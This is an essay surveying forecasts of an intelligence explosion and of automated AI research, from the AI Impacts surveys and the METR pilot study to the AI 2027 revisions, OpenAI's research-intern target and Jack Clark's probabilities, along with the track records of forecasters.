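The research group AI Impacts asked larger samples about an intelligence explosion in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Respondents rated how likely it was that an argument for one is "broadly correct". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reproduces the argument. If "AI systems do nearly all research and development", it says, improvements in AI would "accelerate the pace of technological progress, including further progress in AI", and in under five years this loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude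 faster".

The median answer was between 41% and 60% each time, from 232, 386 and 299 researchers. That makes opinion look more settled than it was. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the full spread for 2016:

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 81–100% | 12% |
| 61–80% | 17% |
| 41–60% | 21% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 26% |

Half the respondents thought the argument was probably wrong, and only 29% thought it was probably right. The word "could" makes the argument easier to accept, since a researcher can agree that the loop could speed up progress tenfold without expecting it to. The argument would also be correct if progress became ten times as fast and then stayed at that pace for decades.

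A related question asked about the period after machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In all three surveys, the median researcher gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster after two years, and an 80% chance after thirty years. These answers did not change between 2022 and 2023, even though researchers brought forward their forecasts of human-level AI by 13 to 48 years, depending on the question. ChatGPT, which came out between those two surveys, may have changed when researchers expected such AI to arrive but not what they expected to follow. All three surveys took place before coding agents did much AI research, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

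AI Impacts also found that forecasts depended on the form of the question. When it asked researchers to name the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of existing, their combined answer was 17 years away. When it named the years and asked how likely human-level AI was by each one, the 50% point was 34 years away. Nobody knows which form gives the more accurate answer.

### A threefold acceleration by 2029

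In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked a more precise question. They surveyed 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, about *effective compute*, which is how much more compute the old methods would have needed to match a new model. If a company trains with twice the compute and its new methods need half as much for the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold.

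The forecasters estimated the chance that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. If it had grown tenfold a year, it would have grown a millionfold in those six years. Matching that in two years would require thousandfold growth each year.

| Condition | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
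| AI beats human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

These are medians from very small groups. The superforecasters more than doubled their estimate when they assumed AI would succeed at month-long projects, while the specialists hardly changed theirs. But the specialists considered the acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. They apparently thought that AI could succeed at month-long projects and still be unable to do a researcher's whole job.

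The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. The specialists gave each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, a median probability above 18%, while the superforecasters' medians were all below 0.5%. The groups still differed when they assumed a tenfold acceleration.

The question is still open, but the last two-year period that could count begins at the end of 2026. METR later found a doubling in the speed of progress at Anthropic. If the same baseline applied, that would not be enough, because two years at double speed produce four years of progress and the question requires six.

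### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known dated forecast is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises it, AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026, then become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially. The resulting intelligence explosion takes AI past the human level in mid-2027 and to superintelligence by early 2028. The group presented this as one possible course of events and has since changed its expected dates several times.

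| Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding comes three to five years later than the group's previous model predicted |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters in the group expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

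The first change came from a new model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their dates earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) because time horizons were growing faster than they had expected. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought full automation would require from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

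The latest change followed METR's assessment of Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a superhuman AI researcher as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. It also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all cognitive work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

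They calculated that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast. When they kept only the simulations that matched the new figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

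The 1.7 figure depends on METR's rough central estimates. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2-fold. A surprising measurement can mean either that the old model was wrong or that the measurement is too high.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that AI research is speeding up but thinks people have changed their forecasts too quickly. He argues that experimental compute is a likely cause of the speed-up. He adds that METR's findings are about automating AI research, not about what follows. Reaching expert level in other fields may require data that an automated AI researcher cannot produce by itself. He thinks METR's findings give people who expected AI to stall at that point no reason to change their minds.

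Naam makes a different objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He finds that the length of real tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than AI 2027 had predicted. Evidence from real work is useful, but his comes from OpenAI and Google, while METR studied Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they examined.

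In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks many forecasters should have revised their forecasts months earlier, when AI companies were reporting faster progress.

### OpenAI's targets and Clark's 60%

OpenAI aimed to build an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026, and announced that month that it had done so. OpenAI both defined the target and judged that it had met it, and according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), its definition limits the intern to well-defined work. Its next goal is a fully fledged automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Romanian news report *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (HotNews.ro, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company might fail completely to reach this goal.

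In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Clark gave a probability of at least 60% that AI research without human involvement would happen by the end of 2028, meaning that a system could plausibly build its own successor autonomously. He did not expect this in 2026, but thought that within a year or two a model might train its successor from start to finish, at least if it was less advanced than the leading models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, he put the chance at 30% by 2027.

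Clark argues that AI research consists mostly of unglamorous engineering. Researchers make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. AI could therefore automate its own development without radical new ideas, though progress would be slower than with them. As evidence, he cites benchmarks such as CORE-Bench, in which AI reproduces the results of published papers. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. AI did less well on a benchmark that involves improving small language models after their initial training. The best systems scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for models that people had trained.

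His forecast is still open. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, where "leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. The forecast may be hard to settle, because people can disagree about whether a system "could plausibly" build its successor if no company lets it try.

If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, Clark's numbers imply about a 70% chance that 2027 will pass without success. They also imply a 30% chance of success during 2028, which would rise to 43% if 2027 did pass without it. The AI Futures Project's November forecast would look much worse in that case.

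### Good records, but no explosion to predict

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked their AI 2027 scenario against what had happened in 2025 (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). They estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and later raised this to about 75%. They had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

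Larger panels, by contrast, have often underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late 2025 survey in which the median expert expected AI to solve 33% of the problems in a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, though that meant solving only five of fifteen problems.

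The same panel is far more cautious about the long run than the AI Futures Project. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey about AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed and, assuming that happens, put the midpoint of the likely dates at 2050. While the survey was running, a new model nearly reached the time horizon the panel expected for the end of the year.

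People who expected rapid progress did better on some short-term questions. Epoch AI found that the median forecast in a survey about 2025 was mostly right on benchmarks related to AI research. Half of those forecasters expected human-level AI by 2030. Their success is a reason to take their next benchmark forecasts seriously, but it is weak evidence about whether r is above 1, because even AI 2027 predicted that AI would contribute little to its own improvement in 2025.

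The recent alarm also rests on fewer independent judgements than there are worried experts. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small circle whose members know one another well, and identifies METR's assessment as the most influential new evidence. If ten forecasters change their predicted dates because of the same heavily redacted assessment, an error in it can mislead all ten.

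Nobody has seen an intelligence explosion, so no forecaster has a record of predicting one. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist before 2000, and von Foerster's date for infinite population passed on 13 November 2026. These failures show that a clear argument or a close fit to data can produce a wrong date, but they are too few and too different from current forecasts to show how often those will fail. Current forecasts also predict much less than infinite growth. A superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 and speed up progress enormously, but progress could still hit a limit on compute or data a few years later.
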